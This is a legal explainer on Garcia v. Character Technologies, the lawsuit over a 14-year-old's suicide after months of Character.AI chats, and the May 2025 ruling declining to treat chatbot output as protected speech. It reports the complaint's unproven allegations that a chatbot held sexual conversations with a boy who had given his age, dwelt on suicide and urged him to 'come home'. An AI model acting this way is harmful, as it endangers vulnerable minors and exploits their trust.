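# Garcia v. Character Technologies: the court ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech

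## The lawsuit and the legal rules behind the ruling

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* was a lawsuit in the federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy who had spent months talking with chatbots on the app Character.AI. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing mainly that the guarantee of free speech in the First Amendment to the US Constitution barred it.

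On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage" (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*). Her order, 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157, was the first ruling in a series of suits by families against chatbot makers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial or appeal.

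### The facts as Garcia alleged them

The following account comes from *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which Garcia's lawyers Bergman, Jain and colleagues filed to open the lawsuit. No judge or jury ever decided whether the account is true.

Character.AI went online in September 2022. Its users chat by text with "characters", which may be celebrities, figures from films and books, or inventions of other users. To build a character, a user fills in a name, a tagline, a short description, an opening greeting and a longer "definition", which is usually sample dialogue. After the greeting, the company's large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, produces everything the character says. Garcia's lawyers wanted to show that the company, not the character's builder, controls the output. They had a tester build a character called Maggie Lawson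 with the instruction that she would never agree to tell anyone a story. When the tester asked for a story about Montana, the character immediately told one.

The app was free, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for extras. Its age rating in Apple's app store was 12+ until about July 2024, when it rose to 17+.

Sewell lived in Orlando and started using Character.AI in April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly with characters named after figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Many of the conversations turned sexual, although he had mentioned his age in the chats. By early summer he had withdrawn from his family and left the school basketball team. He stayed up so late that he was late for school, which cited him six times. In late 2023 he was paying for his subscription with a card meant for the snack machines. A therapist who saw him five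 times that November and December diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and advised him to spend less time on social media, but did not know that he used Character.AI. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character and felt he had fallen in love with it.

According to the complaint, after he brought up suicide, the Daenerys chatbot's replies kept returning to the subject. His parents took his phone away in February 2024 after trouble at school. He found it five days later, on 28 February, and exchanged a few last messages with the chatbot, whose replies urged him to "come home". He died by suicide that evening.

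Garcia argued that the app caused her son's death, citing the timing of his decline, his therapist's view that some addiction was causing it, and his conversations on the app. A defence lawyer could have disputed the first two at length, but the case never reached a jury.

### The defendants and the claims

The lawsuit also named Google, which had several ties to Character Technologies. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had both worked on chatbots at Google, where De Freitas led the team behind a conversational model called LaMDA. They left in 2021 after Google reportedly refused to release a chatbot they had developed (Fortune, 2025). Character Technologies signed a partnership with Google's cloud business in May 2023. In August 2024, the founders told their staff about a $2.7 billion deal under which Google rehired the two men and licensed the startup's model.

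Garcia's lawyers argued that the app continued work begun at Google, claiming that the model behind it "was invented and initially built at Google" (Insurance Journal, 2025). They also alleged that Google had supplied enough money, staff and technology to count as the app's co-creator, and they named Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a defendant too. A Google spokesperson told Payne that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had no part in creating, designing or managing the app. Shazeer and De Freitas argued that they had no connection to Florida and did not belong in a Florida court.

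The complaint contained eleven counts, all under state law:

| Claim | Against | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, failure to warn | All defendants | They knew of dangers in the product and did not tell users or parents |
| Strict liability, design defect | Character Technologies, Google | The product had a dangerous fault in how they built it; Garcia need not prove carelessness |
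| Negligence per se | Character Technologies | The company broke laws against sexual solicitation of minors, which counts as carelessness in itself |
| Negligence (two counts: warnings and design) | Character Technologies | The same faults, but with carelessness to prove |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | All defendants | They acted outrageously, on purpose or recklessly |
| Unjust enrichment | All defendants | They kept a child's fees and personal data that they had no fair claim to |
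| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | All defendants | They offered characters that passed for real people or licensed therapists |
| Wrongful death, survivor action, loss of consortium | All defendants | The routes by which a family and an estate recover for the wrongs above |

Most of these are the claims a person would bring over a faulty car seat. They are awkward here because a claim about a chatbot's design can also be a claim about what it says. Some of the safer designs that Garcia's lawyers said the company could have chosen don't affect the chatbots' words, such as keeping minors out, adding parental controls, and giving users a working way to report harm. But the lawyers also proposed that the chatbots should not say "I" or "me", produce "um" and "uh", or tell personal anecdotes. Besides money, Garcia asked for a court order that would force the company to filter harmful output,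 warn parents, and even delete models trained on children's data.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The complaint was drafted with this law in mind and described Character.AI as a producer of its own content, not a host for other people's. Bloomberg Government reported that, as of October 2025, no defendant in the chatbot suits had invoked Section 230. Without that protection, the defense relied heavily on the First Amendment.

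The main dates are these:

- 22 October 2024: Garcia files the complaint.
- 9 November 2024: She files an amended version. Federal courts hear state-law claims like hers only when the two sides are citizens of different states, and the court had told her it could not work out Google's citizenship from the first version, as Law360 reported in *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son's Suicide* (2024).
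- 24 January 2025: Character Technologies moves to dismiss.
- 21 March 2025: Garcia files her response, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.
- 28 April 2025: The date Conway set for oral argument.
- 21 May 2025: Conway issues the order.
- 1 July 2025: Garcia files a second amended complaint, with more detail on Google's alleged help and on the app's technical design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).
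- August to December 2025: One of the founders tries again to get out of the suit, and Garcia opposes him, as the case history in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows.
- 7 January 2026: A court filing discloses that Garcia has agreed to settle with Character Technologies, both founders and Google, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

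Alphabet was no longer a defendant by September 2025, when Garcia appeared before a Senate subcommittee. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) lists the defendants as Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

### What a judge does with a motion to dismiss

A motion to dismiss is a request to end a suit at the start. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. The Supreme Court tightened this test in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The claim must now be more than conceivable; it must be plausible, though it need not be probable. The judge also need not accept bare legal conclusions such as "the defendants were negligent".

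Garcia's lawyers alleged "upon information and belief" that Google contributed money, staff and technology. Lawyers use that phrase for claims they believe but cannot yet document. Google denied the allegation, but the judge gives the denial no weight at this stage because she has no evidence from either side. She has heard no witnesses, and no expert has explained under oath how the model works.

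That is why such a decision finds no facts, even where it seems to. O'Shea's *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech, and Corporate Constitutional Rights*, a commentary written to support a constitutional amendment, quotes Conway's statement in the order that Sewell "became addicted to the app" within a couple of months. Conway was retelling the complaint, as she had to, though out of context the line reads like a finding by a federal judge. Had the case gone on, Garcia would have had to prove the addiction, and the defendants could have disputed it.

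Under the same rule, a defence, including a constitutional one, can end the suit this early only if the plaintiff's own account of the facts establishes it. Otherwise the case moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, and the defendant can raise the defence again later with evidence. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado that worked on a friend-of-the-court brief against dismissal, argued that whether LLM output is speech depends partly on facts about LLMs that the court did not yet have.

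### Why a mother's lawsuit raises a free-speech question

The First Amendment restrains the government. Garcia is a private citizen who sued private companies, so the government's role in the case is not obvious.

The First Amendment can apply to a private lawsuit because a state uses its power when its courts apply its law to award damages, just as it does when its legislature passes a statute. The Supreme Court held this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama city official won $500,000 from the newspaper for libel. *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) is closer to Garcia's case because it involved a claim she also made, intentional infliction of emotional distress. A jury had awarded millions of dollars to the father of a dead marine after members of a church picketed near the funeral, but the Supreme Court ruled for the church.

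The worry behind these cases is that a large verdict can silence people just as a fine can. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gave Bloomberg Government the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which makes teenage suicide look romantic. He does not think a jury should get to decide that this portrayal was unreasonable. Otherwise, authors would have to write with the most fragile member of the audience in mind.

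But the First Amendment does not bar a claim just because it involves speech. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised a source confidentiality and then printed his name. The Supreme Court let him sue over the broken promise because the law on promises applies to everyone, not just the press. Much of the argument over Garcia's claims is about whether they resemble the funeral case or *Cohen*.

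### Coverage and protection

Whether the First Amendment protects something depends on two questions. The first, called coverage, is whether the amendment applies at all. The second, called protection, is whether, if the amendment does apply, it defeats the law or claim at issue.

Suppose a restaurant customer throws her soup at the cook, and the cook sues. The First Amendment does not cover the throw, so ordinary assault and battery law decides the case. If she instead posts a review calling the soup the worst in town, the First Amendment covers the review and, because it is an opinion, also protects it, so the restaurant loses if it sues. If she writes that she saw the cook spit in the soup, knowing this to be false, the review is still covered, but the restaurant can still win. The court must first apply the constitutional rules on defamation, which allow this claim.

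Conway's "not prepared" sentence is about coverage. Something can be speech and also be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation, as Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government. People who write about the case often confuse the two questions. O'Shea, for instance, says that Garcia's case would be over if the output were speech, which is wrong, or at least much too hasty.

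Franks was referring to the categories of speech that the Supreme Court treats as unprotected. The main ones are incitement, true threats, defamation, fraud, obscenity, sexual material made with real children, "fighting words" likely to start a brawl, and speech that is part of committing a crime. A state can restrict other speech because of its content, but it must usually show that it has a compelling reason and that its rule is narrowly drawn, and few restrictions pass this test.

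The audience's age has a limited effect on First Amendment protection. States may keep some sexual material from minors that adults are free to buy, which is relevant to the sexual conversations Garcia complained of. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children and declined to create a new category of unprotected speech for violence.

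People often invoke incitement for the messages about suicide. The test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. A state may punish someone for urging others to break the law only if the words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it. Courts read "directed to" as requiring intent, "imminent" as meaning more or less immediate, and "likely" as meaning a real prospect rather than a remote chance.

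The incitement test fits a chatbot badly. The alleged last exchange came shortly before the death, but it is hard to say who intended anything by it, since no one at Character Technologies chose the words or saw them before Sewell did. "Lawless action" is a poor fit too, because suicide is generally not a crime, although Franks noted that some states make it a crime to tell another person to do it. If the First Amendment covers the output, a plaintiff in Garcia's position would probably need something other than incitement to overcome that protection, so both sides have good reason to fight hard over coverage.

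### How an LLM produces a reply

An LLM builds its reply one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It takes in the conversation so far, along with any background text such as a character's definition, and computes how probable each possible next piece is. The software picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. A friend-of-the-court brief that O'Shea quotes gives the example of "Today, I walked my …", which a model is far more likely to finish with "dog" than with "iguana". The probabilities come from training, which the developer shapes. Its engineers select the text that the model learns from, then usually train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, which can reward politeness, caution, or whatever keeps people chatting. They also decide which standing instructions accompany each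 conversation and which filters block messages from the user or the model. They design the screen as well, and the complaint objects to the three dots that appear while a Character.AI reply is on its way, as if someone were typing.

Garcia's lawyers described this process in two ways that conflict. In the complaint, they wrote that the company has "complete control" over the characters, which supports holding it liable for what they produce. Matthew Bergman, who signed the complaint, later told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot gets some rough parameters and then "it's on its own", which supports the argument that no human is expressing anything. Both descriptions are partly true, because the developer determines in advance which kinds of reply are likely but doesn't choose the actual sentences.

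## What each side asked the court to decide about chatbot speech

Character Technologies built its motion to dismiss so that the judge would not have to decide who, if anyone, had chosen the chatbot's sentences. In the motion of January 2025 and a later reply brief, its lawyers argued roughly as follows:

1. Garcia wants damages for words that her son read.
2. Words are speech, whoever or whatever produced them.
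3. The public has a First Amendment right to receive speech, and the company may assert that right for its users.
4. For decades, courts have thrown out suits that blamed songs, films, games and broadcasts for suicide or violence.
5. A chatbot is only a new medium, and the rules stay the same when the medium changes.
6. Damages would therefore violate users' rights, and the fear of more verdicts would make a young industry restrict what its products produce.

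This was the first motion to dismiss in any of the families' suits against chatbot makers, Bloomberg Government reported.

### From speakers to listeners

The company could point to the complaint as evidence that the suit was about words, because Garcia's lawyers quoted or attached dozens of messages in it. The company also objected, in a passage that O'Shea quotes, that the changes Garcia wanted to how the characters talk would "radically restrict" the conversations of millions of users.

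The company argued that the source of the words doesn't matter, quoting Justice Antonin Scalia's statement that the First Amendment refers to "'speech,' not speakers" (Bomboy, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, 2025). The line comes from his concurrence in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on what corporations and unions could spend on election messages. It is weaker support than it sounds, because a concurrence is not the opinion of the Court and the speakers Scalia had in mind, from single individuals to "incorporated associations of individuals", were all people or groups of people.

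*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) is a better precedent for the company. Massachusetts had barred businesses from spending money on most referendum campaigns, and the Supreme Court struck down the law. The Court asked whether the law restricted the kind of speech that the First Amendment exists to protect, and left open how far a corporation's own speech rights extend.

The company then relied on the First Amendment right of readers and listeners to receive information. Two Supreme Court cases show how this right works.

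*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law that required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court ruled for him unanimously, reasoning that many people would be afraid to ask the government for such material. The Court relied on Lamont's rights as a reader, so it did not have to decide whether a publisher in communist China had any First Amendment rights.

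The other case, *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), involved a state rule that barred pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. In one part of Virginia, the same antibiotic cost $1.20 at one pharmacy and $9 at another, and customers had no easy way to find out. Consumers, not pharmacists, sued, and they won. But the Court wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and many pharmacists in that case wanted to advertise.

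These cases show that a reader can win without proving that the writer has constitutional rights. But people wrote the *Peking Review* and set the drug prices, so the cases don't establish that a reader can win when there is no writer.

The company's lawyers also said in the motion that the rights of viewers and listeners are "paramount". That language goes back to *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), in which the Supreme Court relied on the audience's rights to uphold a government rule that made stations give airtime to people their programmes had attacked. Listeners' rights can therefore be a reason to regulate a company as well as a reason not to.

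Lamont and the Virginia consumers were also asserting their own rights, while Character Technologies needed third-party standing, which is permission to assert someone else's. Courts normally refuse this permission but grant it more readily in free-speech cases. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the Supreme Court let booksellers assert their customers' rights to challenge a law on the display of sexual material. The law firm Davis+Gilbert describes Character Technologies' defence as arguing that the company could assert its users' rights and that the output was "expressive speech" those users had a right to receive.

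### Earlier suits over songs, films and games

Plaintiffs in earlier suits like Garcia's had usually lost. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, found "a mountain of case-law precedent" supporting the company's claim that courts consistently dismiss such suits on the pleadings, before anyone has gathered evidence. Four well-known cases show how the courts ruled and why.

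*Zamora v. CBS* (1979) also came from a federal court in Florida. Ronny Zamora, who was 15, had killed an elderly neighbour in Miami Beach. He and his parents sued the three national television networks, saying years of watching violent programmes had left him "involuntarily addicted" to them. The judge dismissed the suit. He found that Florida law gave broadcasters no duty to limit the violence in their programmes, and that the First Amendment also barred the claim. He saw no standard a network could use to judge how much violence was too much, and he thought the proposed duty would make it risky to broadcast *Hamlet*.

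In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), the link between the broadcast and the harm was much closer. NBC had shown a television film in which girls in a reformatory sexually assault another inmate. A few days later, a group of minors attacked a nine-year-old girl in San Francisco in a similar way. Her lawyers said the attackers had seen the scene and discussed it. They accused NBC of negligence but conceded that they would not try to prove incitement. The trial judge ended the case because of that concession. A California appeals court agreed, holding that the First Amendment bars a negligence claim over a broadcast like this one unless there was incitement.

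*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) is closer to Garcia's situation. A 19-year-old killed himself after an evening of listening to Ozzy Osbourne, and his parents sued the singer and his record company, citing in particular the song "Suicide Solution". Another California appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It held that the lyrics were not incitement because they did not order anyone to act immediately. It also found that Osbourne and the record company had no duty under negligence law because they could not reasonably have foreseen this death.

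*James v. Meow Media* (2002) arose after a 14-year-old shot dead three girls at a Kentucky school. Their parents sued the makers of violent video games, a film and pornographic websites that he had used. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, mainly under Kentucky law. It ruled that the companies could not have foreseen the shooting and that the ideas and images in a game are not a "product". The judges added that a ruling for the parents would have raised serious First Amendment problems.

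The cases follow the pattern the company described, but less neatly than it suggested. *Olivia N.* got as far as the plaintiff's opening statement at trial. Judges in the other cases relied at least partly on ordinary tort law, so those decisions do not rest on the First Amendment alone.

Plaintiffs have also won some of these cases. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, saying the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury just because someone caused it with words. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had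 conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it meant to help murderers.

Osbourne's record was the same for everyone who bought it, while a chatbot generates each reply for one user, who may have just mentioned his age or state of mind. The judges in *Zamora* and *McCollum* worried about holding artists and broadcasters liable for how unknown people in a huge audience might react. That worry is weaker for a chatbot, but it still applies in part because Character Technologies could not have reviewed millions of conversations by hand.

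### Video games and the new-medium argument

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) was the company's best precedent for treating a chatbot like older media. The case concerned a California law that set a fine of up to $1,000 for selling or renting a violent video game to a minor. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Because the law singled out games for their content, California needed a compelling reason for the restriction. The psychological studies the state relied on did not show that violent games cause children to act aggressively.

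California had argued that games are different because the player takes part in the violence. Scalia, who wrote the opinion, answered that interactive stories were not new and pointed to choose-your-own-adventure books. That reasoning would appeal to Character Technologies, whose users help write every scene. *When Chatbots Talk*, in the newsletter midwesterncitizen, reports that the company likened its output to music, games and online forums.

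The company's motion also quoted *Brown*'s statement that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears. The words come from *Joseph Burstyn v. Wilson*, the 1952 case in which the Court extended free speech protection to film. In 1915 it had treated showing films as a business like any other, outside that protection. A chatbot company would naturally want a judge not to rule the same way about chatbots.

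Still, *Brown* offers limited guidance on chatbot speech. California had conceded that video games count as speech, so the Court did not have to resolve a dispute over whether the First Amendment covered them. The games also had human writers and designers. The law in *Brown* applied to a class of games whether or not they had hurt anyone, whereas Garcia was suing over one alleged injury. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result, warned his colleagues not to assume that a new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing".

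Finally, the company argued in its motion that liability would have a "chilling effect" on Character.AI and on "the entire nascent AI industry". A chilling effect occurs when people who fear a lawsuit hold back lawful speech as well as harmful speech. A chatbot maker might, for example, block every conversation about death, including those that would have comforted a grieving user. This fear is reasonable, but it has constitutional weight only if the output is speech, just as car seat makers' fear of verdicts doesn't give them a First Amendment defence.

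### Garcia's answer

Garcia's lawyers disputed the second step, that words are speech whatever produced them. In their March 2025 response, they wrote that before a company can invoke the First Amendment, "there must first be human expression". They compared the chatbot to a parrot, saying it produces predicted replies without understanding them, and called its output "probabilistic computations", as Law360 reported. They argued that the company was asking the court to "radically expand" the First Amendment to a system whose workings people cannot fully examine or control.

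Garcia's lawyers relied on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had burned an American flag in protest. Burning a flag is conduct, so the Court first asked whether he had intended to convey a particular message and whether onlookers were likely to understand it. Garcia's lawyers argued that an LLM has no intentions in the human sense, so the company had to show intention behind the words.

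The company answered that the intent test doesn't apply because the output is "pure speech". It had the stronger argument on this narrow point. Courts use the *Johnson* test to decide whether an act, such as burning a flag or wearing an armband, communicates anything, and they don't apply it to printed sentences. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court said that protection does not depend on a "particularized message" and cited the nonsense verse of "Jabberwocky" as protected. But "Jabberwocky" had a human author, Lewis Carroll, and courts had never needed an intent test for sentences because they could assume that somebody had written them. Garcia's argument is therefore stronger as a new question than as an application of *Johnson*.

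Her lawyers also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a case about a talking cat. Blackie's owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech, and they asked passers-by for contributions. When the city of Augusta, Georgia, made them buy a business licence, they sued, claiming it had violated their rights of speech and association. They lost because the licence rule was about raising revenue. In a footnote, the appeals court added that it would not hear a claim about Blackie's own free speech, because a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights and because Blackie could, in any case, speak for himself.

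Bomboy quotes Garcia's lawyers as calling *Miles* "a large obstacle" for the defendants, who wanted protection for speech but could not identify a person as the speaker. Character Technologies described the discussion in *Miles* as three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote that did not mention listeners' rights. *Miles* comes from the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in Orlando. But the footnote was not needed to decide that case, and it would defeat only a claim that the chatbot itself had rights, which Character Technologies had been careful not to make.

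Garcia's reply on the right to receive was more damaging. Her lawyers argued that a listener's right derives from a human speaker's, and that none of the people in the case claimed the speech as their own. They also questioned why the defendants should be the ones to protect listeners' rights. They had a good precedent in the "willing speaker" passage of *Virginia Pharmacy*. The company could answer that the passage was about pharmacists and was not written with machines that produce sentences in mind, which is true but doesn't help either side much.

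In the rest of her response, Garcia's lawyers argued that even if the judge found that the output was speech, it would be unprotected, because Character.AI had served Sewell hours of manipulative and obscene output and because speech that furthers harmful conduct gets no protection. This argument is stronger for the sexual conversations than for the messages about suicide, which fit the incitement test badly. "Harmful conduct" is also much broader than the crimes for which courts usually make this exception.

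They also argued that the suit was about design. In the response, they said the issue was "not simply" what the chatbot had told Sewell, but that the defendants had built a product they knew, or should have known, would do such things. They pointed to its lack of age checks, monthly fees and filters for obscene material. The filter is the hardest of these to separate from speech, because it selects messages by their content. According to the complaint, Sewell was already paying a monthly subscription, so a compulsory fee might not have kept him out.

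The design claims raised a separate question under state law. The company said that product liability does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas". Calvert notes that the same defence had worked in California, where a state judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products. Garcia replied that Florida law treats software applications as products. The company could have defeated the strict liability claims on this ground even if the First Amendment did not apply.

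Finally, Garcia's lawyers argued that if the First Amendment did cover the output, the judge should apply intermediate scrutiny, the test courts use for rules that affect speech without targeting its content. To pass, a rule must serve an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. This test would have helped Garcia because it is far easier to pass than the one in *Brown*. But she would have had to persuade the judge that her claims did not depend on what the messages said. That is easier to argue for her claims about missing age checks than for her claims about the messages she blamed for her son's death.

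### What Google and the founders argued separately

Google mainly argued that it had not done anything. In their own motion, Google and Alphabet added that a general allegation of contributing resources was not enough to make them liable. Garcia responded with specific claims, reported by Law360, that Google had supplied the cloud computing the model needed, had later obtained data from teenage users, and had used the startup to release a product too risky for Google's own brand. Google described the same dealings as an ordinary arm's-length business relationship.

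The founders filed their own motions. Shazeer said he could not be liable, personally or as a company officer, for harm caused by the company's service. De Freitas adopted all of the company's arguments, said they were even stronger in his case, and suggested that Garcia had sued him in a "kitchen sink" effort to cover every possibility. These arguments did not depend on the speech question. A ruling that the output was protected speech would have helped every defendant, but even without one, Google could get out of the suit by showing that it had too little to do with the app.

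### Where the two sides really disagreed

Garcia could accept much of the company's argument and still win. She could agree that readers have First Amendment rights, that films and video games are speech, and that most parents who sued over songs and broadcasts had lost. The company could also agree that a cat has no free-speech rights and still win.

The main disagreement was whether words must come from a person to count as speech. In every precedent discussed above, they did, whether the person was a songwriter, a screenwriter, a game designer or a pharmacist. The company read these cases as protecting the words, and Garcia read them as protecting people who had something to say. Both readings are plausible, and the cases can't settle the question because no judge in them had to choose between them.

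TLPC had pointed out that this was partly a dispute about facts. People at Character Technologies had selected the training data and tuned the model, and those human choices might be enough to make the output somebody's expression. On the law, the clinic sided with Garcia, comparing the output to work without a human author, which copyright law does not protect.

The other serious disagreement was whether Garcia could separate the app's design from what the chatbot said. If she could, some of her claims might survive even if every message was protected speech. Otherwise, whether the First Amendment covered the chatbot's output would matter to nearly everything in the suit.

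The company relied on its users' rights instead of its own. Calvert thought this was critical because it let the court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators were speaking. The company could have claimed its own right, for instance by arguing that training and filtering a model are editorial choices, like a newspaper's choice of what to print. But it would then have had to show which human choices the output expressed, and its engineers had not chosen the sentences.

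The company would also have come closer to claiming the messages to Sewell as its own, an uncomfortable position in a wrongful death case. Its lawyers did not give this as a reason, but they very likely thought of it.

The free-speech group FIRE makes a different argument for protection. Its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, compares AI output to expression that people create "with any other tool". This argument relies on a human speaker, whereas the company's argument was meant to work without one.

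The choice of whose rights to assert could matter, because if listeners have rights of their own, a judge can protect what they read without finding a speaker who has rights, as the Supreme Court did in *Lamont*. O'Shea thinks the choice made no difference to the central question, since whether the output is speech doesn't depend on whose rights are at stake. O'Shea is right that the company still needed the output to be speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

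## Reading the order: what was decided and what was left open

Conway discusses free speech on roughly pages 24 to 31 of the order as the court issued it in May 2025, after Google's part in the app and before product liability and the other claims. Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* cites the speech ruling at page 1179 of the published version and the product ruling at page 1180.

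On free speech, Conway decided two points about who has rights, then declined to decide whether the output is speech.

### The chatbot has no rights of its own

In footnote 8, on page 27, Conway wrote that the Bill of Rights does not protect Character.AI, because a chatbot is not a "person". Her wording nearly matches the Eleventh Circuit's footnote about Blackie the talking cat, which Bomboy reported the two sides had argued over.

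Nobody had asked her to decide this. In a friend-of-the-court brief filed a month later, FIRE (2025) wrote that it knew of no party, in this case or any other, that had claimed First Amendment rights for an AI system. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman called the footnote a strawman because Garcia had sued companies, which do have First Amendment rights, and not the chatbot.

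Under footnote 8, the software itself has no rights. The footnote doesn't settle whether users or developers have rights in what the software produces, or whether the text is speech. Even if the company loses on the software's rights, it could still rely on its users' rights, as the reader in *Lamont* relied on his own.

### The company may assert its users' rights

Conway ruled for the company on third-party standing. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) quotes her order: "Defendants can assert the First Amendment rights of its Users." She observed that other courts "regularly recognize the First Amendment rights of listeners", according to Eric Goldman's blog. FIRE noted that she also acknowledged, on pages 25 and 26, that courts relax their usual rules in some free-speech cases so that a litigant can "vindicate the rights of the silenced". That reason fits this lawsuit fairly well,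 because few of Character.AI's millions of users would have hired a lawyer to defend their chats in someone else's wrongful death case.

The ruling helped the company less than it may seem, because the company still had to show that the output was speech. The law firm Akin put "speech" in quotation marks when it summarised this part of the order in *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

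Conway did not have to decide whether Character Technologies has its own speech rights in the output, because the company had not relied on any. Two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, think developers can have such rights. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier* (2025), filed a month after the order, lists choices they regard as a developer's expression, such as which texts to train on, which replies human raters should reward, and which topics the chatbot should avoid.

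They described users as speakers too. A person who asks a chatbot for a poem about trees, or for a polite email about a neighbour's loud music, is using it to say something. Conway's ruling addressed only users' interest in reading a chatbot's replies, not their separate interest in speaking through it.

### Why the comparison with games and social media failed

The company compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games and its chats to conversations with other people on social media. As Akin noted, courts have protected both under the First Amendment.

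Conway found that the defendants had not "meaningfully advance[d]" their comparisons between Character.AI and protected media. She wrote on pages 28 and 29 that her decision depends on "how" Character.AI is similar to those media and "does not turn on whether" it is similar. Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) quotes the passage.

Under *Brown*, video games have First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas. Conway made the same point on page 28 when she described games as "analytically indistinguishable" from other protected media that convey information. The company therefore had to identify this feature and show that the chatbot's output has it too. Chatbot apps and games also both run on a phone, cost money and respond to what the user does, but those features, which a parking app shares, are not why games are protected.

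Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson had made a similar demand a year earlier in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about social media platforms. She wrote that courts must look at how an activity actually works, and that it is not enough for the activity to seem "roughly analogous to a more familiar example from our precedent."

On page 29, Conway wrote that speech "communicates ideas" and has a message even when that message is unclear or open to interpretation. FIRE considered this enough to decide the question in the company's favour, since the complaint is full of chatbot messages that communicate ideas to users, but Conway did not draw that conclusion.

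The best-known sentence in the order also comes from this passage: "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (page 28). The judge was criticising the defendants' argument and did not rule out a better one. Goldman expected the defence to respond by spelling out the comparisons at summary judgment, the stage after discovery when a judge can decide a claim on the evidence without a trial.

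### Justice Barrett's hypothetical

Conway next asked whether the output is expressive. She discussed the test for expressive intent that Garcia's lawyers had taken from the flag-burning case. Then, in a short paragraph on page 31, she called Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody* "instructive".

*Moody* concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank their users' posts. Trade associations for the platforms brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that, on the record so far, the First Amendment protects the editorial judgments behind Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

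Barrett joined that opinion and wrote separately to explain why such questions can be hard. She started from the rule that the First Amendment protects a platform's function "only if it is inherently expressive". Then she imagined three ways for a platform to decide what its users see:

1. People at the company decide to remove posts that promote a particular candidate or take some position on public health, and they create an algorithm to find and delete those posts. The First Amendment protects this, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting with no person involved, because it "would simply implement" a choice that people made.
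2. The algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like, such as posts similar to ones the user has engaged with before. Here, Barrett wrote, the First Amendment implications "might be different".
3. The owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove "hateful" content, and an LLM determines what is hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice.

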